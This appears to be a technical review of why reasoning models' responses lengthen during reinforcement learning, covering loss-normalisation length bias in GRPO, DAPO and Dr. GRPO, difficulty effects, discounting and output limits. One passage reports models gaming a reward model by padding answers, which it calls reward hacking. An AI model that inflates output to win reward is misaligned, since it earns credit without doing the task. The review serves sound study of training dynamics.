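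The imbalance matters because a single token determines whether the response continues. Suppose a model reaches a wrong answer after 100 tokens, then either stops or writes "Wait" and continues for 900 more tokens, but is still wrong. Training lowers the probability of the stop token with a weight of 0.01 and that of "Wait" with a weight of only 0.001. On average, this raises the odds of writing "Wait", even though continuing didn't correct the answer.

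Dividing the loss by answer length favors longer answers when they are wrong but shorter ones when they are correct. With an advantage of +1, each token of a correct 100-token answer gets +0.01, while each token of a correct 1,000-token answer gets only +0.001.

### Why the net effect depends on the mix of answers

These two effects can cancel, because GRPO's advantages always sum to zero within a group. *Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that in a group of G responses with k correct ones, each correct response gets an advantage of √((G − k)/k) and each wrong one gets −√(k/(G − k)). In the earlier group of four, the one correct response gets +1.73 and the three wrong ones get −0.58 each, so the wrong answers together weigh no more than the correct one.

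The share of wrong answers still matters if the model behaves differently on the questions it tends to fail. Suppose all responses start at 1,000 tokens, and the bias makes wrong answers 10% longer and right ones 10% shorter. If 80% of answers are wrong, the average rises to 1,060 tokens, but if only 20% are wrong, it falls to 940. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* likewise argues that low accuracy leads to longer responses and high accuracy to shorter ones. However, it describes the bias as fairly minor in ordinary GRPO, because the contributions of right and wrong answers roughly balance.

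The spread of lengths matters too. If a model has the same small chance of stopping at every token, whatever the question, then GRPO's push toward continuing is proportional to the average of 1/|o| among wrong answers minus the average among right ones. Short responses dominate these averages, so a few very short wrong answers are enough to push length up, even if most wrong answers are long.

### Three divisors, one example

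*DAPO* divides the summed token terms by the total number of tokens in the group. Dr. GRPO divides them by a constant, such as the output limit. The table compares the three rules on a group made up of the two wrong answers above and two correct answers of 450 tokens each. The group has 2,000 tokens, an average of 500 per response. The table uses 2,000 as Dr. GRPO's constant and leaves out the factor of 1/4 that all three rules share. It also keeps the advantages at ±1, although Dr. GRPO's would be ±0.5 here. The last row applies the simple stopping model, with a stopping chance of 1 in 500 at each token.

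| Response | Length | Weight per token, GRPO | Weight per token, DAPO | Weight per token, Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 100 | −0.01 | −0.002 | −0.0005 |
| Wrong | 1,000 | −0.001 | −0.002 | −0.0005 |
| Correct | 450 | +0.0022 | +0.002 | +0.0005 |
| Correct | 450 | +0.0022 | +0.002 | +0.0005 |
| Push toward continuing | | +0.0066 | −0.0008 | −0.0002 |

The right answers in this group are shorter on average than the wrong ones (450 tokens against 550), so training with DAPO's or Dr. GRPO's divisor makes responses shorter. But with GRPO's divisor, the heavy penalty on the 100-token wrong answer outweighs everything else, and training makes responses longer.

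Within a single group, the DAPO and Dr. GRPO weights differ only in scale, but they can differ more across questions. If one question's responses average 5,000 tokens and another's average 500, DAPO's formula gives each token in the first group a tenth of the weight of a token in the second. Code that totals the tokens over the whole batch removes this difference, so length then affects only the size of each update.

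He, Luo and colleagues (2025) point out in *VL Norm* that the GRPO and DAPO divisors also shrink the updates as responses lengthen, which could slow learning late in training. A constant divisor avoids this. The problem is probably smaller in practice, since common optimizers such as AdamW rescale the updates.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

Dr. GRPO also stops dividing advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. That division causes a separate bias, which Liu and colleagues call a difficulty bias, toward questions that the model almost always or almost never solves.

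In a group of 16 responses, before dividing by the standard deviation, the positive advantages add up to 4 if half the responses are correct and 0.94 if only one is. The harder question therefore has 23% as much weight as the easier one. Dividing by the standard deviation raises the totals to 8 and 3.87, so the harder question has 48% as much weight. A question with 15 correct responses gains as much from the division as a question with one.

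This divisor does not favor long or short responses to the same question, but it could still affect average length by changing which questions influence training most.

*Part I* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of common training techniques, tested removing the standard deviation. On easy problems, rewards soon became nearly identical, and dividing by their small standard deviation inflated the updates and destabilized training. Subtracting the mean alone worked better. On hard problems, rewards stayed varied and the choice made little difference. This test normalized rewards over a whole batch, so it is only indirect evidence about GRPO's per-question division. In another test, subtracting each question's mean and dividing by the batch's standard deviation worked best. This method avoids the difficulty bias because every question has the same divisor.

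### The Dr. GRPO experiments

Liu and colleagues compared GRPO and Dr. GRPO on the Qwen2.5-1.5B base model, using questions from the MATH training set. Neither run had a KL penalty.

Response length rose along with reward under both methods. Under GRPO, it kept rising after the reward gains had slowed, while Dr. GRPO limited this further growth. On five mathematics benchmarks, wrong answers were substantially shorter after training with Dr. GRPO than with GRPO, and accuracy was similar. The paper plots these differences without giving token counts, so the share of the growth that Dr. GRPO prevented can't be calculated precisely.

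The timing of the growth in length is consistent with the length bias. While accuracy is rising quickly, longer responses may be contributing to the gains. Once accuracy levels off, further growth is harder to attribute to better reasoning, and the length bias could explain it without any such improvement.

A second comparison used Llama-3.2-3B after extra pretraining on mathematics. Under GRPO, accuracy and response length again rose together. Dr. GRPO reduced the growth in length, which suggests that this joint rise alone is poor evidence that a model has learned to reason at length.

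Both comparisons used small models, and because Dr. GRPO removes two divisors at once, they don't isolate the effect of either. The length divisor probably explains the difference in wrong-answer length, because it acts on length directly. The correction doesn't appear to reduce accuracy much in larger models. Liu and colleagues used Dr. GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B to 43.3% on AIME 2024 in 27 hours on eight A100 GPUs.

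### The same division in PPO code

The standard PPO objective adds up the token terms without dividing by the response's length. Liu and colleagues examined five open-source PPO implementations for language models (TRL, OpenRLHF, verl, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero) and found that all five divided by response length.

They suspect that the habit came from pretraining, where developers pack text into blocks of a fixed length. Averaging over a block then means dividing by a constant, which is harmless. In reinforcement learning, the same line of code divides by the response length, which the model controls. The practice predates GRPO and has since appeared in written formulas as well. *Part I*, for example, includes the division in its PPO objective.

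The bias may also be harder to cancel in PPO, because its advantages come from a value model and need not balance between right and wrong answers within a group. If the value model overestimates rewards, negative advantages outweigh positive ones, which strengthens the preference for long wrong answers.

Every version of Open-Reasoner-Zero's KL comparison had the bias, so it may account for some of the growth in response length that the penalty suppressed.

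### DAPO's token-level loss

In *DAPO*, Yu and colleagues averaged the loss over tokens because dividing a long response's loss by its length makes the model learn less from each step of good reasoning and weakens the penalty for faults. They saw many overlong responses filled with gibberish and repeated words, which the original loss did little to discourage.

Yu and colleagues' before-and-after curves show entropy and response length rising excessively under the per-response average. The token-level loss limited both increases. It added only one point of accuracy, but they report that it made training more stable and the growth in length healthier.

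This supports Liu and colleagues' account on a much larger model (32 billion parameters against 1.5 billion). It also suggests that some of the extra length comes from responses stuck in loops. These responses are wrong and very long, so GRPO applies almost no penalty to each token. If a looping response runs to 20,000 tokens with an advantage of −1, each token gets a weight of −0.00005, compared with −0.002 for each token in a 500-token wrong answer.

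### Measured gaps between right and wrong answers

*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota, 2026) compared the lengths of right and wrong answers under both kinds of averaging in training without a KL penalty. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, averaging per response left wrong answers much longer than right ones, and training was unstable. Training was stable on a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

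They trace the difference to how much response lengths varied at the start of training. For a given question, the standard deviation of length was 110% of the mean in the Qwen3 base model, compared with 45% in the distilled model. The more the lengths vary, the more unequal the weights produced by dividing by length.

In another experiment, they tried GFPO, which is meant to shorten responses by training only on some of those sampled. They sampled 16 responses per question and trained on the 8 shortest. Responses grew longer than in the DAPO baseline, especially late in training. They suggest this happened because the model was never penalized for long wrong answers. If so, GFPO is an extreme case of the length bias, because it gives long wrong answers no weight at all rather than a small one. This explanation remains a hypothesis, since GFPO's developers did report shorter responses.

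*R²PO* (2026) gives token counts for a much easier task. On 100 grade-school problems from GSM8K, wrong answers averaged 281 tokens for the base model and 295 after 100 steps of GRPO, while right answers stayed at 212. The paper attributes the wider gap to the length bias, but the gap could also have widened because an improving model stops failing the easier questions, and the harder ones it still fails tend to have longer responses anyway. The comparison between GRPO and Dr. GRPO is more convincing because accuracy was similar under both, so the failed questions were probably similarly difficult.

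### The case against averaging over tokens

Averaging over tokens gives long responses more influence, which some researchers regard as another bias. In the example group, each token has a weight of 0.002 under DAPO's rule, so the two wrong answers have a combined weight of −2.2 and the two right ones +1.8. The side with the longer responses outweighs the other in the update even though the advantages balance, an effect Huang and colleagues call sign-length coupling.

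Their alternative, Balanced Aggregation, averages over tokens separately for right and wrong answers, then weights each average by the number of responses in that group. In the example, each token gets −0.0018 in a wrong answer and +0.0022 in a right one, so the wrong answers total −2 and the right answers +2. Each token in the 1,000-token wrong answer is now penalized as much as each token in the shorter one.

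Huang and colleagues trained two models on two sets of mathematics problems and tracked the loss. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the loss drifted far above zero under token averaging but stayed close to zero under the other two rules. They take this as confirmation of the coupling. It is weaker evidence of harm, though, because longer wrong answers are enough to make the token-averaged loss positive. In the example group, that loss is +0.1 before the policy has changed.

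Liu and colleagues show that summing the loss over tokens and dividing by a constant gives, on average, the correct gradient of the expected reward. Sign-length coupling is therefore not a preference for length in the way that GRPO's bias is. Long answers gain influence whether they are right or wrong. When the wrong answers are longer, as in these runs, the extra influence pushes responses to become shorter.

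The main drawback of the coupling is probably noise. He et al. measured the gradients of 128 responses to one question and found that the variance grew in proportion to response length. If responses are also independent, DAPO's and Dr. GRPO's divisors give updates that are noisier, relative to their size, than GRPO's. For the example group, He et al.'s formula gives 39% more relative noise.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide for practitioners, goes further and attributes the length bias itself to token averaging. It recommends averaging within each response first, the rule Liu and colleagues identified as the cause. The guide is right that long responses have more influence under token averaging. But it also says that each token in a long wrong answer gets a smaller penalty, and this happens only when the loss is divided by that answer's own length. Averaging within each response to stop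 responses from growing could therefore bring the bias back.

The table gives accuracy in percent from the two most direct comparisons. He and colleagues' results are the best scores during training, and Huang and colleagues' are averages over six benchmarks at the last step. The last column shows each team's own method, and a dash means the team did not test that rule.

| Comparison | Per response (GRPO) | Total tokens (DAPO) | Constant (Dr. GRPO) | Own method |
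|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, Countdown, 3B | 81.1 | 80.0 | 78.1 | 84.7 |
| He and colleagues, Countdown, 7B | 82.7 | 80.4 | 79.0 | 82.1 |
| He and colleagues, mathematics, 3B | 50.9 | 50.5 | 50.2 | 51.7 |
| He and colleagues, mathematics, 7B | 57.3 | 57.8 | 57.6 | 59.2 |
| Huang and colleagues, DAPO problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 34.5 | 33.6 | – | 34.2 |
| Huang and colleagues, DAPO problems, Qwen3-1.7B | 44.8 | 43.6 | – | 47.0 |
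| Huang and colleagues, Polaris problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 31.7 | 32.9 | – | 33.2 |
| Huang and colleagues, Polaris problems, Qwen3-1.7B | 46.1 | 43.5 | – | 46.4 |

None of the three standard rules is best in every setting, and most of the differences are small. Token averaging's best scores, averaged over the four settings, nearly matched those of Balanced Aggregation (42.1% against 42.2%), but by the last training step its average had fallen to 38.4%, compared with 40.2% for Balanced Aggregation.

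The method He and colleagues propose in *VL Norm* performs well in this table but does not remove the length bias. They call it unbiased because the expected size of the update no longer depends on length. However, their derivation assumes that a response's length is unrelated to its gradient, and this assumption fails when longer wrong answers receive a lighter penalty. In its main form, the method still weights each response in a group by 1 divided by its length, as GRPO does. Its good scores therefore suggest that a length-biased loss can train an accurate model, at least with output limits of 3,072 or 8,192 tokens.

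Huang and colleagues expect token averaging to do better when response lengths vary widely, and per-response averaging to do better when lengths are similar but wrong answers are consistently longer. This fits the instability that Nohara and colleagues saw in a base model with widely varying lengths. It also fits *Part I*, where token averaging worked better for the base version of Qwen3-8B and per-response averaging usually worked better for the version with further training. The Countdown results fit less well, because He and colleagues also started from base models but found that per-response averaging beat both alternatives.

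### How much growth remains without the bias

Removing the length divisor does not always shorten responses. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* studied GSPO, a variant of GRPO that computes one probability ratio per response and clips whole responses instead of single tokens. With the higher upper clipping limit that DAPO introduced, GSPO discards more wrong answers than right ones. Right answers then dominate the update, so the divisor's main effect is to reinforce short right answers more strongly than long ones. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct with otherwise identical settings, responses grew under GRPO and shrank under GSPO.

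Multiplying each response's loss by its length cancels the divisor. With this change, responses to the validation problems were longer on average than under GSPO, at 3,940 tokens instead of 2,611 for Qwen2.5-7B-Base and 11,014 instead of 6,757 for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct. Accuracy on AIME 2024 was also higher, by 2.9 and 6.9 percentage points respectively. The divisor had therefore been keeping responses shorter in these runs.

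Responses also grew substantially in other runs that used token-level averaging from the start. DAPO's final recipe did not use the length divisor, so the divisor can't have contributed to the growth of its responses to about 5,000 tokens. Nohara and colleagues also used token averaging to train Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and length rose throughout training when they updated the policy once per batch. With 16 updates per batch, both length and accuracy declined.

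No experiment has measured how much of the length growth in a typical GRPO run comes from the bias. The Dr. GRPO curves suggest that the bias matters most late in training, after accuracy has leveled off, and mainly in wrong answers. The early growth, which accompanies rising accuracy, mostly remains after the bias is corrected.

Growth that remains after the correction isn't necessarily useful. When Nohara and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with token averaging, its responses to AIME 2024 problems grew to an average of over 12,000 tokens, and it solved 19.5% of the problems. When they trained the same base model with an added length penalty that was stronger on easier questions, it averaged about 6,600 tokens and solved 24.7%.

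## Whether harder problems explain longer answers

Responses still grew in the Dr. GRPO runs after the correction for length bias. The evidence partly supports a common explanation for this growth, which is that difficult problems take more reasoning, so rewarding correct answers also lengthens responses. Models write more on harder problems and often need to, but their responses also lengthen on easy questions they could already answer, where the extra text doesn't improve accuracy.

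If harder problems explain longer answers, length should grow mostly on questions the model often gets wrong, because the model can't earn more reward on questions it always answers correctly. Length should also stop growing once extra tokens no longer help, and it should rise along with accuracy. The translation experiment by Feng and colleagues fits that last prediction poorly, because most of the quality gains came before the outputs got longer.

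### More tokens for harder problems

The best-known evidence for this explanation is an analysis in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. DeepSeek tested the finished DeepSeek-R1 model on 366 problems from mathematics competitions held in 2024. The model used fewer than 7,000 reasoning tokens on the simplest problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest, with an average of 8,793. It solved 61.8% of the problems in a single attempt. GPT-4o, which does not use long reasoning, solved 24.7% and averaged 711 tokens.

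This shows how one trained model divides its tokens among problems, but not which problems' answers grew most during training. Suppose a base model wrote 300 tokens on easy problems and 800 on hard ones, and training multiplied both by 22. The trained model would write 6,600 and 17,600 tokens, much like DeepSeek-R1, even though its answers to hard problems had grown by no larger a factor. DeepSeek-R1 was also trained on written solutions before reinforcement learning, so it may divide its tokens differently from DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

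For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the same supplement tracks accuracy on the five difficulty levels of the MATH problem set. Accuracy on levels 1 to 3 quickly reached 90–95% and stayed there. On level 4 it rose from about 78% to 95%, and on level 5 from about 55% to 90%. If difficulty drove the growth in length, responses to problems on levels 1 to 3 should have stopped getting longer early, while responses to level 5 problems kept growing. The analysis doesn't give response lengths by level, so it doesn't show whether this happened.

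Some problems require long responses from a given model. *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) ran OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on a fixed set of problems with different output limits. Raising the limit from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens cut the share of problems that counted as hard from 33.1% to 10.6% and raised average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks from 61.2% to 78.9%. The model did not change, so the gain came from letting it finish its responses. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's jump at step 8,200, when its limit doubled, probably had a similar cause.

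Another model might solve the same problems in fewer tokens. On AIME problems that five models all solved, the trillion-parameter model in *Ring-Zero* averaged 6,368 tokens, less than half as many as any of the other four.

Extra tokens also help only a model that can make use of them. Before DeepSeek-R1-Zero, DeepSeek tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters. Their responses grew longer but tended to be repetitive, and accuracy on AIME did not meaningfully improve. In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a 14-billion-parameter model was more accurate and wrote much longer responses than an 8-billion-parameter model trained in the same way. The questions should have been easier for the larger model, so if difficulty alone determined length, its responses would have been shorter.

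### Larger and more varied training sets

The data comparison in *Open-Reasoner-Zero* seems to support the difficulty explanation. The smallest training set was the 7,500 questions of MATH. The largest added competition problems and other reasoning tasks, for a total of 57,000 questions according to the figure's caption (the text gives a range up to 30,000). Larger sets increased reward and response length on both the training questions and MATH500. Every model answered the same MATH500 questions, so the differences there must come from changes in the models.

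However, size, variety and probably difficulty all increased together. The model also repeats questions sooner on the smaller set. At 128 questions per step, it gets through 7,500 questions in 59 steps and 57,000 in about 445. A model that keeps seeing the same questions soon answers most of them correctly and has little left to learn from them. Accuracy and length could then both stall on the smaller set, even if the larger set were no harder.

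A related experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests that harder training questions are not always necessary to improve accuracy. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on four question sets, ranging from 2,000 basic arithmetic problems to Open-Reasoner-Zero's 57,000 questions. With DeepSeek's prompt template, which suits this model badly, narrow question sets limited accuracy. With the template made for Qwen's mathematics models, training on grade-school problems gave the best final accuracy, nearly doubling accuracy on much harder tests. The comparison covers only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the easy problems also lengthened responses.

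Average response length can also rise during training because the mix of questions changes. If a training set has 50 easy questions that get 500-token responses and 50 hard ones that get 2,000-token responses, the average is 1,250 tokens. If the training code then drops 40 of the easy questions because the model reliably answers them correctly, the average becomes 1,750 tokens without any response getting longer.

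*Dynamics-Predictive Sampling for Active RL Finetuning of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested a method that permanently removes a question once the model has answered it correctly in every sample. With a 7-billion-parameter model, average response length rose sharply late in training, which the paper attributes to the harder questions that remained. DAPO also skips fully solved questions, so its batches shift toward harder questions as the model improves. Measuring length on a fixed test set avoids this problem because the questions stay the same.

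### Longer answers to questions already solved

*Ring-Zero* tested the first prediction by tracking simple questions that the model answered correctly on its first attempt. Responses to them kept getting longer during training, a pattern the paper calls length inertia. One weakness is that the paper picked these questions from each batch as training proceeded. As the model improved, it could get harder questions right on the first attempt, so the tracked questions may have become harder over time.

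*Mitigating the Length-Scaling Tax with Online Distillation* (2026) avoids this by using fixed sets of easy questions. At five points during the training of Qwen3-4B-Base, from step 0 to step 100, the researchers selected the questions that the model solved at least 87.5% of the time and followed each set through the rest of training. Accuracy stayed largely stable on all five sets while answers kept getting longer. This is the clearest evidence against the prediction that growth stops when extra tokens stop improving accuracy.

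Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) report the same pattern in *Anti-Length Shift*. They selected questions for which every sampled response was already correct at the start of GRPO training. Because there was no KL penalty toward a reference model, these questions contribute nothing to the update as long as every sampled response remains correct. Responses to them still grew longer, on both training and test problems, so the growth must have come from training on other questions.

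Their explanation is that one set of parameters serves every question. Hard questions make words such as "wait" and "however" more likely, and each of these can start a new stretch of reasoning. The model then uses them on easy questions too. In their runs, such words and response length increased together both on questions the model always solved and on those it solved less than 60% of the time, but they increased more on the hard ones. Training the model to imitate written solutions, without any reward, also lengthened its responses to the easy questions.

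These results change the difficulty explanation more than they refute it, because hard questions may cause the growth even when much of it appears on other questions. However, the growth on hard questions may not come from useful reasoning. Wu and colleagues divided each response's loss by its length, and the resulting length bias could also have taught the model to keep writing.

*Ring-Zero* instead attributes the growth in length to its token-level loss. In a test on a 104-billion-parameter model, this loss lengthened responses considerably, while averaging within each response kept length flat. Liu and colleagues found the reverse, but the GSPO experiments showed that the divisor can affect length in either direction. The paper also claims that more tokens are a safer way to collect a high cumulative reward, which does not fit a reward given once per response. Answers to easy problems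 also grew longer under Wu and colleagues' per-response averaging, so length inertia doesn't require a token-level loss.

A weak KL penalty evidently does not prevent responses from growing longer. *Ring-Zero*'s first training stage used β = 0.0001 and replaced the reference model every 400 steps. Training collapsed when the team removed the penalty in a separate comparison, so that run can't show how length would have developed in stable training without the penalty.

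The comparison of output limits in *Ring-Zero* also counts against the third prediction. Doubling the limit to 32,000 tokens nearly doubled average length but improved reward only marginally, so most of the added tokens did little to improve reward. The average doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that the model became wordier on all problems alike, because a large increase on the hardest problems could produce the same figure.

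### Reflection before and after training

Self-reflection seems to be the most direct link between longer responses and better reasoning, but it was present before reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues gave 500 MATH questions to several base models and looked for reflection using both keywords and a second model's judgment. Nearly all the models showed it, including DeepSeek-V3-Base, from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero. In one response about Pascal's triangle, DeepSeek-V3-Base wrote, "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again."

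Training therefore made an existing behavior more common. This may be why answers can so easily grow longer even on questions that don't need it, since training only has to raise the probability of a few words the policy already uses. Reflection became more frequent in R1-Zero, but the earlier comparison of its responses showed that this did not reliably come with higher accuracy.

*Open-Reasoner-Zero*'s finding that correct responses with reflection words were longer than average has a similar weakness. Models probably reflect more on hard questions, and hard questions get longer responses anyway. A fairer comparison would check whether reflective responses were right more often than other responses to the same question.

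*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) examined the model's internal activity for signs of what the extra text does. The researchers trained on a single question at a time and tracked features, which are patterns of activity that they matched to kinds of text. Training on a hard question lengthened responses and strengthened two features matched to connective filler. Training on easy or medium questions weakened both features, and training on an easy question strengthened features for short calculations.

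This supports the idea that hard questions drive the growth, but it also suggests that some of the added text only resembles reasoning. The evidence is limited, because the labels for such features are interpretations and training on one question differs greatly from a normal run. Connecting phrases might also help organize a long solution even if they contain no calculation.

### When the answer grows instead of the reasoning

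Zeng and colleagues' work shows what can happen when the reward itself favors long text. They trained Qwen3 base models without a KL penalty on a mixture of mathematics, science and general requests such as writing tasks. A program can't check a piece of writing, so a separate reward model scored the general responses from −5 to 5. The models wrote their reasoning and final answer in separate sections, so the researchers could measure the length of each.

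On the general requests, the 8-billion-parameter model's reasoning stayed about the same length while its answers grew rapidly. Zeng and colleagues regard this as reward hacking, since reward models tend to score longer answers higher. We can infer little from this result about rewards that check correctness, but it shows that total response length is a poor measure of reasoning, because growth in the answers alone could easily be mistaken for deeper thought.

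After the researchers added a length penalty, reasoning and answers grew together. Part of this penalty applies when the answer is more than 512 tokens longer than the reasoning. For example, a 1,000-token answer after 200 tokens of reasoning is 800 tokens longer, which lowers the reward by 0.375. Another 288 tokens of reasoning would remove this part of the penalty, whatever they contained, so the longer reasoning in this version is not good evidence that the tasks required it.

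The type of task still affected response length. When the team trained on general requests alone, even with the length penalty, both sections became abnormally long after about 50 steps, and the team stopped the run at around step 150. Including mathematics and science problems made the growth much more gradual.

### The length at which accuracy peaks

Longer reasoning does not always improve accuracy. Nohara and colleagues trained three models with several methods of length control, each at different strengths, to get policies that differed in average response length but had otherwise similar training. In many cases, accuracy rose with length up to a point, then leveled off or fell.

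The 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model performed best at an intermediate length on all four mathematics benchmarks and on programming problems. For Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME 2024, the 6,600-token policy described earlier beat the one that averaged over 12,000 tokens. Qwen3-1.7B was a partial exception, since its policy without a length penalty matched or slightly exceeded the best penalized one. No single length is best for all models and tasks.

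To find out how answers go wrong, Nohara and colleagues sampled many responses to each problem and grouped those with the same final answer. Mode accuracy is the share of problems on which the most common answer is correct. Mode leakage is the average share of responses that give some other answer. The following invented example has two problems and ten responses to each:

| | Medium-length policy | Long policy |
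|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | 9 correct | 6 correct |
| Problem 2 | 2 correct, 5 agree on a wrong answer | 4 correct, the rest scattered |
| Average accuracy | 55% | 50% |
| Mode accuracy | 50% | 100% |
| Mode leakage | 30% | 50% |

The long policy is less accurate on average, although its most common answer is right on both problems. Nohara and colleagues found this pattern in their longest-writing policies. Mode accuracy kept rising with length, but individual responses strayed more often from the most common answer, which eventually outweighed the gain. Responses from policies that wrote too little also disagreed with one another, but their most common answer was more often wrong because the model had not yet settled on a good one.

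The value of extra length therefore depends partly on how people use the model. Someone who takes a single response does best near the peak, while someone who takes a majority vote over many may gain from longer responses. The peak is also specific to these training runs, which had a 16,000-token limit and a fixed number of steps. A longer run might teach a model to use long responses more reliably.

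### Useful and wasted tokens

*Ring-Zero*'s final model shows how quickly the benefit of extra tokens can shrink. It has three modes, which the team trained with different system prompts and output limits. The table gives accuracy in percent on four sets of competition problems:

| Mode | Average tokens | AIME 2024 | AIME 2026 | HMMT February 2026 | IMOAnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2,353 | 82.3 | 68.8 | 52.5 | 54.1 |
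| Medium | 8,085 | 90.9 | 90.8 | 74.1 | 70.8 |
| High | 20,817 | 93.2 | 91.4 | 78.4 | 72.7 |

Going from the low to the medium mode adds about 5,700 tokens and 22 percentage points on AIME 2026, so the model clearly needs much of that length. Going from medium to high adds another 12,700 tokens but only 0.6 points. On the harder HMMT problems, the same step adds 4.3 points, a small but probably real benefit. The high mode might have improved more with better training, since the team reports a shortage of very long training examples and some interference from the shorter modes.

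Other gains are too small to interpret confidently. In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026), raising the training limit from 8,000 to 12,000 tokens on medium-difficulty questions moved average accuracy from 44.0% to 44.4%. The paper presents this as a sign that length matters, but two runs could easily differ by 0.4 points by chance.

At the other extreme, *Ring-Zero* describes a run in which responses grew rapidly while reward did not improve. The model kept adding garbled text after its answer because the format rule did not require it to stop. Requiring an end-of-sequence token after the answer fixed the problem.

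Wu and colleagues tried to remove wasted tokens without shortening solutions to difficult problems. Their method applies only to questions where every response is correct, and it truncates any response more than three standard deviations longer than the group's average. A response that loses its final answer this way gets no reward, so the model learns to avoid excessive length. The method changes only about 0.5% of responses.

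The results for a 32-billion-parameter distilled model show how the necessary length varies with difficulty:

| Version | AIME 2024 accuracy (%) | AIME 2024 tokens | MATH-500 accuracy (%) | MATH-500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.4 | 10,299 | 94.3 | 3,557 |
| Trained with an 8,000-token limit | 73.2 | 4,151 | 95.0 | 1,369 |
| Trained with a 4,000-token limit | 65.3 | 2,622 | 94.5 | 861 |

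On MATH-500, the model could use three-quarters fewer tokens with no loss of accuracy. On AIME, it could use less than half as many tokens, but the stricter limit removed reasoning it needed. The table does not isolate the effect of the cutoffs, because the output limits themselves shortened responses and training changed the model in other ways.

Average reward and response length can rise together for several reasons, so their curves alone cannot separate necessary length from waste. Researchers can change a finished model's output limit to test whether its responses need more room. They can also track response length on a fixed set of easy questions during training to see whether it grows where there is nothing to gain. To detect smaller benefits of length, they can compare policies that had similar training but produce responses of different lengths, using both average accuracy and mode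 accuracy, and repeat the runs to rule out chance. None of these papers tracked a fixed set of easy questions in matched runs with and without a KL penalty, so it is unknown whether the penalty mainly restrains wasted tokens or useful ones.

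## Discounting, wrong answers and output limits

Several other settings lengthen or shorten responses, and they often change with the KL penalty when a team moves to a new recipe. DAPO, for example, dropped the KL term but also directly penalized very long responses. Anyone comparing length curves from two recipes could mistake the effect of the discount factor, the value model or the output limit for an effect of the KL penalty.

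### The discount factor

A discount factor γ below 1 makes a correct answer worth less the later it arrives. At γ = 0.9999, a reward of 1 is worth about 0.90 if it arrives after 1,000 tokens and about 0.37 if it arrives after 10,000. An approach that succeeds 40% of the time in 1,000 tokens then has an expected return of about 0.36, and a 10,000-token approach would have to succeed about 98% of the time to match it.

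Discounting moves a reward closer to zero as the response gets longer. If wrong answers score 0, they stay at 0 at any length, so discounting favors brevity only among correct answers. If wrong answers score −1, discounting penalizes a long one less than a short one (−0.37 against −0.90), which would encourage the model to keep writing when it is failing.

*Open-Reasoner-Zero* reports that γ below 1 shortened responses and made it hard to improve final performance. It reports this in a single sentence, without the values tried or any curves, so the size of the effect is unknown. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes a similar problem. With a lower discount factor on the correctness reward, the model switched approaches more often and gave up on any that did not soon lead to an answer.

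Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, got better results. Their argument starts from an approximation for γ close to 1. If a policy succeeds with probability p, and its successful responses average L tokens, its discounted return is about

p · [1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1)]

When γ is close enough to 1, the most accurate policy is best, and length matters only between equally accurate policies. How close γ must be depends on the problem and the available policies. In the example above, 0.9999 is too low, because a 10,000-token approach that succeeds 60% of the time would have a lower expected discounted reward than the short one that succeeds 40% of the time.

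In GRPO experiments by Ayoub and colleagues, discounting cut the average response of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K from 218 tokens to 170, and accuracy stayed at 91.1%. On AIME 2025, responses from Microsoft's Phi-4 fell from 1,264 tokens to 800 and accuracy rose from 14.0% to 19.3%, a difference of fewer than two problems out of 30. Accuracy held up partly because they reported only values of γ that had matched the undiscounted run's accuracy in training. In a separate sweep on Qwen3-1.7B, lower values of γ kept shortening responses but could reduce accuracy.

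These models had already learned to follow instructions and only had to shorten their responses, whereas Open-Reasoner-Zero's base models had to learn long reasoning from scratch. A discount hinders that learning from the start of training.

Ayoub and colleagues also kept a KL penalty, and regularly reset the reference model, because a policy trained with discounting can collapse into stopping early. Their penalty slowed the shortening of responses, as it seems to have done in the Countdown experiments.

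Discounting probably explains few of the differences between published runs. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) finds that nearly all training frameworks set γ to 1.

### λ and the value model

PPO's λ, which Open-Reasoner-Zero also varied in its KL experiments, affects length less directly. At each token, PPO computes how much the outlook has changed:

δₜ = rₜ + γ · V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

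where V is the value model's prediction of the final reward. The advantage adds up these changes from token t onward, with shrinking weights:

Aₜ = δₜ + (γλ) · δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)² · δₜ₊₂ + …

With γ and λ both at 1, the intermediate predictions cancel, and the advantage is the final score minus V(sₜ). At λ = 0.95, the last term, which contains the final score, has a weight of 0.006 for a token 100 places before the end and practically zero for one 1,000 places before it. The training signal for earlier tokens therefore comes from the value model's predictions rather than the final score.

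λ affects response length through the value model's errors. If the value model were exact, any λ would give the right advantages on average. Unlike γ, λ does not change which responses earn the most reward.

*Open-Reasoner-Zero* compared λ = 1 with λ = 0.95. At λ = 1, training reward rose quickly to about 0.8 and stayed there. At λ = 0.95, it rose slowly and fluctuated, and response length became unstable.

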